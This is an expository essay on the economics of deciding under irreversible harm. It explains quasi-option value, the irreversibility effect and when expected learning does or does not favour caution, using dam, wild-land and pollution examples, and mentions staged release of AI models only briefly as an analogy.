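# Gating or step-by-step deployment when harm is irreversible and thresholds are unknown

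## The choice between holding back and going step by step

Some activities have benefits that people can estimate fairly well and dangers that they cannot. A government or firm that wants to go ahead with one must decide how much it needs to know first, while evidence is still coming in. Environmental economists took up this problem in the 1970s, when they studied projects such as the development of wild land, and later applied the same tools to climate change and genetically modified crops. More recently, economists have applied them to the release of increasingly capable AI models.

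Suppose a government is considering a dam and has a good idea of what its electricity would be worth. Nobody knows whether one hillside above the planned reservoir would stay stable once its foot was under water, and a slide into a full lake would send a wave over the dam and onto the towns below. The government could forbid any filling until geologists' findings about the slope meet a standard set in advance. Or it could let the water rise ten metres, monitor the slope for three months, and allow another ten metres if the instruments show no movement. A company with a new AI model faces the same kind of choice. It can keep the model in the laboratory until tests show that it would not, say, help an amateur build a weapon, or it can offer the model to a few hundred customers, study what they do with it, and then widen access.

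A gate is a rule that forbids a step until stated evidence of safety exists, like the government's ban on filling. Incremental deployment is expansion in small steps, each conditional on how the last one went, like the ten-metre rises. The two overlap, because staged filling has a condition at every stage and so amounts to a series of small gates, while a strict gate is often followed by a cautious first step. The difference is that a strict gate requires the evidence before anyone does the dangerous thing at all, whereas under incremental deployment, doing a little of it supplies the evidence for doing more.

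### Kinds of harm

A decision or harm is irreversible when undoing it is impossible or possible only at high cost. A species that lived only in a flooded valley does not return when engineers remove the dam. The OECD handbook *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* applies the word to any decision that commits resources or creates costs that nobody can recover. This includes money spent on a turbine hall that has no good second use, as well as damage to nature. The handbook also treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, since a cleared primary forest may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much the same but has a different ecology. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, models these degrees by letting the owner of developed land restore it at a fixed cost per unit.

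Whether a decision can be reversed and whether its harm can be reversed are separate questions. The government can drain the reservoir, but that will not bring back people a wave has already drowned. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) outsiders have downloaded. Even when the company can switch a model off, it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

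Harm also differs in how it arrives. A stock hazard grows gradually as a quantity accumulates, as warming grows with the carbon dioxide in the air. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, contrasts greenhouse gases, some of which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, with noise, which troubles people only while someone is making it. A threshold is a level beyond which harm jumps and may not reverse, as when a hillside holds with the water at eighty metres but collapses at eighty-one. The hard cases are those where nobody knows the threshold.

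A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a standing dam has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, its hazard rate is 1% a year, and its chance of lasting fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The difference between a hazard rate and a threshold matters for policy because it affects whether waiting adds risk. If the only danger is a threshold with an immediate effect, raising a reservoir's water level adds risk, but keeping it for another year at eighty metres, where it has already stood safely, does not. Under a constant hazard rate, each year carries the same risk as the first, however many have passed safely.

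### What evidence is worth

Both policies depend on people changing their minds based on evidence, and Bayes' rule is the standard account of how they should do so. A person starts with a prior, the probability they give to each possible state of the world before seeing the evidence. They then multiply each state's prior by its likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if that state is the true one. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the revised probabilities.

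Suppose that the government gives the hillside a 10% chance of being unstable and commissions a survey. If the slope is unstable, the geologists raise an alarm 80% of the time. If it is sound, they raise a false alarm 20% of the time. After an alarm, the probability that the slope is unstable becomes

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

After an all-clear it becomes 0.02 / 0.74, or about 2.7%. The alarm comes up 26% of the time and the all-clear 74% of the time, and the average of the two revised figures, weighted by those chances, is again 10%. This is a general identity in Mäler's framework. So a government that orders a survey can expect to be better informed, but not, on average, to be reassured. It may even become less sure than it was, since an alarm raises the figure to 31%, which is closer to 50% than 10% is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change,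 the United Nations body that reviews climate research, likewise observed in IPCC (2007) that new knowledge about climate sometimes increases uncertainty.

The survey has value, in the economists' sense, only if it could change the government's decision. Suppose the dam brings a net gain of 100 million if the hillside holds and a loss of varying size if it slides. For each size of loss, the government fills the reservoir if the expected result is positive. Assume for now that the survey is free and takes no time.

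| Loss if the hillside slides | Without the survey | After an alarm | After an all-clear | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | fill | fill | fill | 0 |
| 400 million | fill | do not fill | fill | 14 million |
| 2 billion | do not fill | do not fill | fill | 32 million |
| 5 billion | do not fill | do not fill | do not fill | 0 |

In the 400 million row, filling without a survey has an expected gain of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400, or 50 million. With the survey, the government fills only after an all-clear. Out of a hundred such valleys, it would fill 72 sound ones, gaining 100 million each, and 2 that slide, losing 400 million each, for an average gain of 64 million across the hundred. The last column shows the difference, 14 million, which is the most the government should pay for the survey, including fees and electricity lost to the delay.

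The two zeros have different causes. With a loss of 100 million, the government would fill the reservoir whatever the geologists reported. With a loss of 5 billion, it would never fill it, because filling makes sense only if the chance of a slide is below about 2%, and even an all-clear leaves that chance at 2.7%. A gate that relied on this survey would therefore amount to a permanent ban, and a regulator who wanted anything else would have to ask for a better test. It's easy to write a gate without checking whether any available test could satisfy it.

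When the information comes from putting off an irreversible step, economists call the resulting gain quasi-option value.

### Where the labels come from

The two strategies are called "learn then act" and "act then learn", names that come from the climate economics of the 1990s. The American energy modellers Alan Manne and Richard Richels did most to establish them. Manne and Richels (1991) treated climate policy as a kind of insurance in *Buying greenhouse insurance*, and the IPCC traces the phrase "act then learn, then act again" to a book they published the following year.

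The terms "learn-then-act" and "act-then-learn" originally had a narrower meaning than they now suggest. In Webster's description, Manne and Richels compared choice under perfect certainty with choice under uncertainty that is later resolved. Modellers drew the two cases as decision trees. In the learn-then-act tree, the planner finds out whether climate change will be mild or severe before choosing a level of emissions, so each state of the world gets its own best path. In the act-then-learn tree, the planner must make one choice of emissions for the first decade or two that serves both possibilities, and can switch to a strict or lax path only after finding out which is true. Learn-then-act was a benchmark, not a recommendation to wait, because it assumed that the planner got the answer free and before the modelled period began. The difference in expected cost between the two trees is the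 value of having the answer at the outset.

Outside the models, people did argue for waiting, but they meant delaying emission cuts. Webster (2000) describes the climate debate as a choice between acting to reduce emissions now and waiting until more is clear, with "wait to learn" as the most common argument for doing less. The IPCC (2007) volume on the impacts of climate change uses "act" in a similar way, for investment in emission cuts, adaptation and research. A country that waited therefore kept burning coal in its power stations, and the stock of greenhouse gas in the air kept growing. The OECD handbook identifies two irreversibilities in this case: money spent on emission cuts that turn out to be unnecessary cannot be recovered, and warming cannot be reversed if the cuts come too late.

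In arguments about AI, "act" usually means deploy, so waiting avoids the risk, at least for that model. (A legislature that "acts on AI", however, is normally restricting it.) In climate policy, "act" means cutting emissions, so anyone who applies a climate result to AI without accounting for the difference will reverse its meaning. An economist who said in 1995 that countries should wait and learn before cutting emissions was recommending that the risky activity continue while the evidence came in. In the AI debate, that is the position of people who want to release models and see what happens.

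From here on, "learn-then-act" means holding back a risky activity until uncertainty about its harm has narrowed, and "act-then-learn" means starting the activity, watching the results and adjusting. In both terms, "act" refers to the risky activity, whatever the subject. Early and deep cuts in emissions are therefore learn-then-act, although their supporters called them action, and continuing to emit until the science improves is act-then-learn. Learn-then-act is usually carried out with a gate, and incremental deployment is the careful form of act-then-learn.

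### What decides between them

The choice depends largely on whether anyone can undo the step. Mäler points out that a decision-maker who can later reverse a decision fully and without cost can leave the prospect of better information out of the analysis. She can start, watch the results and stop if necessary. This works only if reversing the decision also reverses the harm, which an off switch doesn't guarantee.

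The choice also depends on how the missing information can be obtained. If geologists can learn about the hillside from boreholes, waiting is useful. If they can learn how the rock behaves only when it is wet, studying a dry valley will not settle the question, and a gate that requires an answer first is in effect a ban. The OECD handbook says there is nothing to gain from delay that cannot reduce ignorance. AI developers face the same uncertainty about tests. Some dangers may show in a laboratory, and others may appear only when many people use a model for purposes the testers did not think of.

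Small steps give protection when harm also appears in small amounts. If harm is gradual, ten metres of water produce a little movement in the slope, and the engineers can stop there. If there is a threshold, the instruments may show no movement until the last step. Delayed effects can remove the protection even when harm is gradual. Suppose the hillside takes two years to respond to a rise in the water, and the government adds ten metres every three months because all the readings are good. The reservoir will be eighty metres deep by the time the slope responds to the first ten, so the earlier readings were very weak evidence that the slope was safe.

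But delay also does harm. Electricity that the valley does not supply has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a coal plant whose smoke shortens lives, and a useful AI model that stays in the laboratory helps nobody outside it. The size of the harm depends partly on whether the benefit is lost or only postponed. Surveying for a year before building a dam that will run for a century means losing roughly a year's net benefit, whereas a gate that no test can satisfy means losing the whole century's.

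## Why waiting has value when a step cannot be undone

The hillside survey was free and instant, so the government could have had the findings and filled the reservoir on the same day. Real findings take months or years. A government that goes ahead in the meantime gets some benefits early, but if the step cannot be undone, the findings will arrive too late to use. Three papers from 1974 deal with the value of still having a choice when the findings arrive.

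Allen Kneese reviewed studies of pollution damage and found that they generally treated uncertain costs as certain. Arrow and Fisher (1974) took up this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They showed that in some important cases uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefits, and that an efficient policy will then restrict the activity to some extent.

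Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps more often than is optimal. This holds even if the planner is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average result. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. Economists now use the phrase for the general claim that a person who expects to learn more before her next choice should take a less irreversible position today. Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) concerns the value of keeping options open when the thing at stake is irreplaceable.

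### A worked example

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) give a compact version of the model in *Option Value*. A planner decides what to do with a tract of wild land, once now and once in the next period. Land she develops now stays developed, while land she leaves wild can still be developed or left wild later. She knows what development would earn in the first period, but its value in the second depends on something she cannot know yet, such as whether a plant that grows only there will turn out to be useful.

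Suppose that developing the land now earns 2 in the first period. In the second period, having it developed is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6, or −12 with a probability of 0.4. Land that is still wild counts as zero, so the −12 is the net loss if the planner has destroyed something valuable. She has three possible results to consider:

Develop now: 2 + (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 12) = 3.2

Wait and learn nothing: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 12) = 1.2

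Wait and learn the true state: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

A planner who waits and learns nothing faces the same odds in the second period. Development is still worth 1.2 on average, so she develops then, and waiting has only lost her the 2. If she learns the true state, she develops in the good case and leaves the land alone in the bad one.

An analyst who works with averages compares 3.2 with 1.2 and recommends developing now. If the state will be revealed, the planner should instead compare 3.2 with 6, and wait. The quasi-option value is 6 − 1.2, or 4.8, and including it reverses the decision.

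The analyst calculates the average correctly but wrongly assumes that next year's planner will act on today's average, even though she will know more by then. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this assumption may seem irrational but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made it.

The 4.8 is also the loss that waiting avoids, 0.4 × 12. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the choice between developing now and waiting, because a planner who waits can still get the +10. If it were +1,000, developing now would be worth 597.2 and waiting 600, which is the same difference of 2.8. The planner should develop now only if the first-period gain exceeds the chance of the bad outcome times its size. With a gain of 2 and a possible loss of 12, that chance must be below one in six.

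This calculation does not assume risk aversion, which makes quasi-option value different from the older idea of option value. In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod proposed that people place an extra value on keeping a good available when they are unsure about future demand or supply. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) explains that this option value comes from risk aversion, and Fisher adds that it can be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to their term to distinguish it from Weisbrod's.

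### The general result

The proof takes only a few lines. Let B₁(1) and B₁(0) be the first-period benefits with and without development, and B₂(1) and B₂(0) the second-period benefits, which depend on the state of the world. E[...] means the average over the possible states, and max means the larger of two numbers. The value of developing now (D), of waiting when no news is coming (N), and of waiting when the planner will learn the state (L) are:

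D = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]

N = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(1)], E[B₂(0)]}

L = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(1), B₂(0)}]

N and L differ only in when the planner chooses. In N she picks the one action with the best average value across all states. In L she sees the state first and picks the best action for it, and L is the average of the results. L cannot be smaller than N, because she could always ignore what she sees and do what she would have done anyway. This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, which is a convex function. D is the same whether or not news is coming, because the land stays developed whatever the news is.

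So under these assumptions, if waiting is right when no news is coming, it is also right when news is coming. The prospect of news changes the decision from developing to waiting whenever D lies between N and L, as 3.2 lies between 1.2 and 6. A planner who ignores that prospect can therefore err only by developing too much.

As with the dam survey, information that could not change the decision has no value, so L equals N. Graham-Tomasi finds a similar condition in a model with many periods, where the prospect of better information matters only if some possible findings would favor development and others would count against it.

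Waiting can have value even when development is worth more on average. Fisher and Hanemann applied their formula to a perennial wild relative of corn found in remote mountains in Jalisco, Mexico. If breeders could produce a perennial crop from it, farmers would no longer have to replant every year. Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a 25% chance of yielding any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and development a 90% chance, with a maximum of $7 billion. On average, development was worth $3.111 billion in the second period and preservation $0.763 billion. The quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion, so developing immediately was justified only if it earned at least that much more than preservation in the first period. An analyst comparing only averages would have developed for any first-period gain over preservation. Fisher and Hanemann call the example partly hypothetical,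 and they assumed the probabilities, so the figure illustrates the method and is not an estimate for Jalisco.

Planners rarely get certainty, and a less reliable study is worth less. Suppose that in the worked example the planner can wait for a study that identifies the true state 80% of the time, whichever state it is. She develops only after a favourable finding, so waiting is worth (0.6 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.4 × 0.2 × 12), or 3.84. That is much less than the 6 she would get by waiting for a perfectly reliable study, but more than the 3.2 from developing at once. If the study is right only 70% of the time, waiting is worth 2.76, and she should develop at once. The break-even point is about 74%. A gate that holds up a project until a study is finished can therefore do more harm than good if the study provides some information but too little for the stakes.

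### Quasi-option value and the value of information

The 4.8 is the quasi-option value, which is different from the value of information. Hanemann (1989) showed this in *Information and the concept of option value*. He defines quasi-option value as L − N, the gain from learning for a planner who has already decided to hold back in the first period. The value of information in the whole problem is max{D, L} − max{D, N}, the gain from learning for a planner who is free to make the best first-period choice both with and without learning.

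The table below shows how they differ as the first-period gain in the worked example changes. A gain of −1 means that clearing the land costs more than it earns in the first period. In every row, waiting is worth 1.2 without news and 6 with news.

| First-period gain | Develop now | Best choice if no news is coming | Best choice if the state will be revealed | Quasi-option value | Value of information |
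|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | wait | wait | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | develop | wait | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 6.2 | develop | develop | 4.8 | 0 |

With a first-period gain of 5, the planner develops whether or not news is coming, so the value of information is zero. The quasi-option value is still 4.8, because it measures what the news would have been worth had she waited. Fisher and Hanemann prove that the quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information.

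A large quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. When development looks better on average in the second period, as it does here, the planner should wait if the quasi-option value exceeds the first-period gain from developing. Comparing the quasi-option value with the project's total value can give the wrong answer. With a first-period gain of 4, for example, developing now is worth 5.2 in total, which is more than the quasi-option value of 4.8, but waiting is worth 6.

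Arrow and Fisher originally presented quasi-option value as a subsidy, according to Fisher and Krutilla's *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (1983). A planner who ignores the information that will arrive later values leaving the land wild at 1.2 and developing it at 3.2, so she develops. A subsidy of 4.8 for leaving the land wild for now would raise the value of waiting to 6. She would then correctly wait, but because of the subsidy rather than the coming information. Graham-Tomasi prefers to define quasi-option value as the equivalent tax on development, and points out that this tax no longer equals the value of information when the planner can develop any fraction of the land.

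### The dispute over the Dixit-Pindyck option value

*Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, examines a similar problem for a firm. In its best-known example, a firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for 200 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either 300 or 100, with equal chances. The interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, its expected profit is 600 in present value. If it waits a year and builds only if the price goes up, the figure is 773. The difference, 173, is the value of being able to postpone. Dixit and Pindyck compare it to a call option on a share, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price.

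Fisher argued that this option value and quasi-option value are formally equivalent, which would let environmental economists use the many results on investment and financial options. Mensink and Requate disputed this in 2005. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), they showed that Fisher's argument relied partly on a faulty inequality and that the two values are equal only in special cases, and Fisher conceded the point in a reply.

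Fisher took the value of the best decision when the planner allows for news, max{D, L}, and subtracted the value of the best decision when she doesn't, max{D, N}. He then cancelled the terms that appeared in both, leaving L − N. The cancellation is valid only if waiting is the best choice in both cases. In the worked example, waiting is best only when the planner allows for news, so the difference is 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, not the 4.8 that L − N gives. In the widget example, the quasi-option value is 227, while Dixit and Pindyck's value is 173.

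The two values also use different baselines. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the gain over a now-or-never choice, while quasi-option value is the gain over a choice the planner can postpone without learning anything. If the first-period gain in the worked example is −1, a planner with a now-or-never choice would develop for a gain of 0.2. The Dixit-Pindyck value is then 5.8, which is more than the quasi-option value because it includes the benefit of avoiding a bad first year as well as the benefit of learning. Here the two values agree only when the first-period gain is zero.

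The 2015 paper recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value for practical work. Its main objection to quasi-option value is that it ignores what the project would earn today. The Dixit-Pindyck value falls by one for each extra unit of current earnings and reaches zero when it is right to go ahead at once, which is a good reason for a firm that wants a single number to prefer it. The paper also claims that Hanemann was wrong that quasi-option value can never be less than the value of information. The claim is correct if "value of information" means the gain over a now-or-never choice, as the 4.8 and 5.8 show. But Hanemann's statement holds under the definition that he and Fisher use, which lets the uninformed planner postpone.

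The choice of definition doesn't affect when to wait, because both approaches compare D with L and give the same answer with the same inputs. But readers can misinterpret a published figure if they don't know which definition it uses. The OECD handbook, for instance, defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the better of two immediate commitments, to develop now or to preserve forever. In the worked example, that definition gives 2.8 and Hanemann's gives 4.8.

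### Evidence on how people respond

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's result in a laboratory. Subjects first made a choice framed as a portfolio decision, in which they picked how flexible or irreversible a position to take, and then made a second choice framed as an investment decision. As the theory predicts, they took less irreversible positions when they expected to learn more before the second choice. Rauchs and Willinger concluded that the data strongly supported Henry's result.

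So people can respond to the prospect of new information without a cost-benefit manual, which the analysts Fisher described were failing to do. But that prospect was built into the experiment, whereas a regulator has to guess whether a study will settle anything. The experiment does not show how well regulators make that guess.

Estimates from real decisions are scarce and vary a lot. The OECD handbook reports that Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of tropical forest in Costa Rica justified conserving more of it. They also found that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest is worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa and found that the cost of committing now, and so giving up a year of learning, was more than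 75% of what respondents would pay on average for the improvements. The Iowa sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

Planners can also look for a project that keeps the irreversible one available for later. Denant-Boèmont and Hammiche (2000), in *Information Gains of the Policy Maker*, applied quasi-option value to a choice between an irreversible motorway and a more flexible rail project that would let the government postpone its decision on the motorway.

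### What the result assumes

The planner in the model learns the true state in the second period whether or not she has developed any land. Fisher and Krutilla defend this assumption for wild land, where the uncertainty is mostly about the value of species that nobody has studied. Botanists learn a plant's uses through research, which requires its habitat to survive. In the Jalisco case, clearing the land for a modern hybrid would have destroyed the wild corn and any chance of learning its value. Fisher and Krutilla treat the assumption as an empirical judgement, though, and acknowledge that if the information comes only from developing, some development may be worthwhile for what it reveals.

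The timing also favours waiting. The news arrives after one period, and developing late gives the planner the same second-period benefit as developing early, so by waiting she loses only the first-period gain.

Another assumption is that benefits are proportional to the amount of land developed. If one hectare is worth developing, then all of them are, so the proof compares only developing the whole tract with leaving it all wild. Hanemann found that the result does not hold in general when the planner can choose any amount in between and benefits are not proportional. Fisher and Krutilla suggest a partial solution. The planner divides the land into parcels, each with its own proportional benefits, ranks them by suitability for development, and applies the all-or-nothing rule to each in turn. The prospect of news then reduces the share of the land that she develops. This requires that the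 value of one parcel not depend on what happens to the others, which they admit is less plausible. For example, a road through the middle of a forest affects the animals on both sides of it.

Finally, the irreversibility effect applies cleanly when only one of the two choices is irreversible. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of the geysers in Yellowstone National Park, which could supply geothermal power. If the United States keeps the geysers and later needs the energy, Congress can repeal the park's protection. If power companies extract the hot water, the underground pressure will eventually drop too low for the geysers to erupt, and no technology can restore them. The effect applies less cleanly when holding back also causes a permanent loss.

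## When the prospect of learning does not call for caution

The 1974 results apply to a planner who either develops a tract of land or leaves it wild, but most risky activities are matters of degree. A country chooses how high to fill a reservoir or how much carbon dioxide to emit, and the last unit is usually worth less than the first. Today's choice may also affect later welfare directly, not only through the options it leaves. Carbon dioxide emitted this decade does harm in the next, whatever the government decides then. Under these conditions, a planner who expects to learn more sometimes has good reason to do more of the risky activity today.

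### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when expected learning raises a first choice and when it lowers it. His planner chooses an amount x₁ now, sees some evidence about the unknown state of the world z, revises her probabilities p by Bayes' rule, and then chooses a second amount x₂. If U(x₁, x₂, z) is the total benefit, the best she can expect once the evidence is in is

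J(x₁, p) = max over x₂ of E[U(x₁, x₂, z)]

where the average uses the revised probabilities. Let J′(x₁, p) be the slope of J in x₁, which is the value of one more unit of the first choice. Now suppose that she could be waiting for either of two studies, and that one is more informative, meaning that no decision-maker would ever do worse with it than with the other. Call her best first choice x₁* if the better study is coming and x₁** if the poorer one is. Epstein proved that

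x₁* ≥ x₁** if J′(x₁*, p) is convex in p

x₁* ≤ x₁** if J′(x₁*, p) is concave in p

If J′ is neither, the direction depends on the odds and on the studies.

Revised probabilities average out to the prior, as they did with the dam survey, and a better study spreads them further around that average. Spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average output. So if the value of one more unit of x₁ is convex in the probabilities, it is higher on average when the better study is coming, and the planner chooses more x₁. If it is concave, she chooses less.

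Epstein applied this to a planner who can pave farmland for highways, now or later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. Here x₁ is the farmland she keeps. Suppose one more hectare would be worth 10 more as a farm than as a road if food becomes scarce, and 10 less if it doesn't. If p is the chance of scarcity when she later decides whether to pave the hectare, keeping it now adds 20p − 10 when that is positive and zero otherwise, because she can still pave it. At p = 0.5 with no study coming, keeping it adds nothing. With a study that will move p to either 0.8 or 0.2, keeping it adds 6 or 0, an average of 3, so she keeps more land. The irreversibility effect holds here even though she can pave any amount and each extra hectare of road is worth less than the one before.

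A study that could move p only from 0.75 to 0.6 or 0.9 would make no difference, because she would keep the hectare either way.

Keeping land matters later only because of the choices it preserves, but savings also determine how rich the saver will be. Epstein considered a person who saves some of her wealth, learns something about the return on next period's savings, and then decides again how much to spend. Spending can't be undone, so the irreversibility effect suggests that she should save more if she expects to learn about returns. But learning will also help her invest better, and someone who expects to be better off later can afford to spend more now.

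The net effect depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes gambling with a given fraction of her consumption. Someone with a value of 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve her consumption. With a higher value she refuses the toss, and with a lower one she takes it. Epstein assumed that this value is the same at every level of wealth, and found that expected learning raises her savings if the value is below 1, lowers them if it is above 1, and does not change them if it is exactly 1.

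He also showed that being less uncertain today and learning sooner can affect the first choice differently. How cautious to be therefore depends on both how much people know now and how much they will know before the next decision.

### Prudence against risk aversion

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known version of the precautionary principle, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when ordinary decision theory supports a similar principle. They compared two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects its scientists to learn more about that risk, and asked which should hold back more today.

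People in their model consume amounts c₁ and c₂ of a good in two periods. A share δ of the first amount is still toxic in the second period, and each toxic unit then destroys x units of consumption, where x is unknown. Society maximises

u(c₁) + E[max over c₂ of E(v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)))]

where u and v are the utility functions for the two periods, and the inner average uses whatever scientists have found out by then.

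Better science has two opposing effects on c₁. People can adjust their later consumption to the true danger, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to cut consumption now. But their later consumption will also vary more with what the scientists find, and people who dislike an uncertain future consume less now to prepare for it. This second tendency, called prudence, is why people save more when their future income becomes riskier. Absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues found that better information lowers c₁ only if P is larger than 2A.

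For constant relative risk aversion a, the calculation is short:

v(c) = c^(1−a) / (1−a)

v′ = c^(−a),  v″ = −a·c^(−a−1),  v‴ = a(a+1)·c^(−a−2)

A = a/c and P = (a+1)/c

So P exceeds 2A when a + 1 > 2a, or a < 1. The prospect that scientists will learn more is therefore a reason to consume less if a society would accept the coin toss, and to consume more if it would refuse. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of a run from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining why shares have paid so much more than bonds would take a value of about 30. Over most of that range, the prospect of better science is a reason for less precaution in this model.

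The condition determines whether learning lowers or raises today's consumption for a common family of utility functions, in which risk tolerance is linear in consumption. It also does so for small risks and for cases where x has only two possible values. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for any utility function outside that family, learning lowers today's consumption for some risks and raises it for others, so no attitude to risk outside the family can justify the principle by itself.

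In the model so far, society could make up for past consumption. Gollier and colleagues then added the constraint that c₂ cannot be negative, so nobody can remove what is already there faster than it decays. They solved an example in which x is either 0.8 or 1.15, and compared no learning with a study that would move the probability of the worse case from 50% to either 70% or 30%. With a = 0.5, the prospect of the study cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With a = 1, it had no effect without the constraint, but with the constraint a good enough study lowered consumption. With a = 2, the effects of learning and of the constraint opposed each other, and improving the study lowered consumption slightly at some levels of quality and raised it at others.

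In this model, the constraint matters only if bad news would make people want to consume a negative amount, which is impossible. For the climate, the equivalent is wanting emissions below zero. In 2000, Gollier and colleagues thought this rather unlikely for greenhouse gases, but that judgement looks less safe now that many governments' climate plans rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

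### How often the effect fails

Fisher and Hanemann returned to the question with Urvashi Narain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), which argued that the effect holds more widely than these results suggest. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they pointed out that the conditions Gollier and colleagues built on it are therefore also only sufficient. Gollier and colleagues were looking for conditions that guarantee the effect for every possible improvement in information. Even without such a guarantee, the effect may hold for a planner who expects one particular study.

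Narain and colleagues also changed the usual definition, which tests whether expected learning leads to a smaller first step. They tested whether it leads to a more flexible one, because the smallest step isn't always the most flexible. In Epstein's model, a firm has to order its capital before it learns what its product will sell for, and can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, a small plant allows a wider range of output, because the firm can hire more people when the price is high. Otherwise, a large plant does. Epstein had found that expected learning sometimes raises the capital order and sometimes lowers it, and considered the effect ambiguous. Narain and colleagues showed that, for a standard type of production function, expected learning always moves the order towards the more flexible plant. This result depends on measuring flexibility by the range of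 possible output, which is reasonable for a factory, but anyone applying it elsewhere would have to choose a measure again.

Narain and colleagues accepted two cases in which the prospect of learning does not call for caution. One is a 1984 mathematical counterexample by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, in which benefits rise and fall repeatedly as the activity increases. Narain and colleagues thought it too odd to matter much in practice, and a small change to it restored the case for caution.

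The other is Epstein's saver. In his utility function, her risk aversion is the reciprocal of her elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing she is to move consumption between periods. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% rise in the reward for waiting raises later consumption relative to earlier consumption by 0.5%. Narain and colleagues ran simulations with a utility function that lets risk aversion and the elasticity vary separately. When the elasticity was above 1, expected learning never reduced savings, however risk-averse the saver was. When it was below 1, learning could reduce savings at low or high risk aversion. So the cause of the failure is a low willingness to substitute consumption over time. A person who wants to spend about the same amount in every period uses the gain from better information to spend more now.

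Narain and colleagues regard this as a special case, because analysts normally add up a project's benefits over time without caring how evenly they are spread. That is fair for a dam or a stretch of farmland, but less convincing for an activity big enough to change how rich a country is, since people care how their total consumption is spread over time. On the standard utility function, a risk aversion of 30 implies an elasticity of one thirtieth, far below 1. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more general test, under which the effect holds if the value of information rises with the flexibility of the first choice.

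### Money sunk in controls and harm that stays

The savings problem shows that the prospect of learning can weaken the case for restraint even when only one choice is irreversible. Environmental policy usually involves two irreversible choices. Pollution may do lasting harm, but the money spent on a scrubber for a power station can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Epstein modeled a different form of the second choice, in which a producer can order machines now at a low price or later at a higher one. The more she will learn before the later order, the fewer she buys now. If the machines are scrubbers, expecting to learn leads her to install less pollution control today.

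Suppose a town discharges waste into a lake and doesn't know whether the waste is harmful. If it is, discharge in the first decade does damage of 6, and discharge in all later years does 18. Controlling the discharge for the whole time costs 10. The town may learn the truth at the end of the first decade.

In one version, control means building a treatment plant that costs 10 whenever the town builds it and has no other use, while the lake clears itself once the discharge stops. The chance of harm is 50%. If the town discharges now and will learn nothing, it expects to lose 3 in the first decade. After that, it expects to lose 9 by carrying on or 10 by building, so it carries on and loses 12 in total. Building now costs only 10, so it should build. If the town will learn after the first decade whether the waste is harmful, it can build later only if needed. Its expected loss from discharging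 now is then 3 + (0.5 × 10) = 8, which is less than 10, so it should discharge.

In the other version, the town can rent filters, for 4 in the first decade and 6 for all later years, but harmful waste ruins the lake permanently in the first decade. If the town discharges now and the waste is harmful, the full damage of 24 is done and renting filters later is pointless. The chance of harm is 40%, so the expected loss is 9.6. If the town rents now and learns nothing, it will keep renting, because that costs 6 and discharging later has an expected loss of 7.2. The total cost is then 4 + 6 = 10. If the town rents now and then learns the truth, it will keep renting only if the waste is harmful, so the expected cost is only 4 + (0.4 × 6) = 6.4.

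| Version | Is news coming? | Expected loss if the town controls now | Expected loss if it discharges now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant has no other use, lake recovers | no | 10 | 12 | control |
| Plant has no other use, lake recovers | yes | 10 | 8 | discharge |
| Filters are rented, lake does not recover | no | 10 | 9.6 | discharge |
| Filters are rented, lake does not recover | yes | 6.4 | 9.6 | control |

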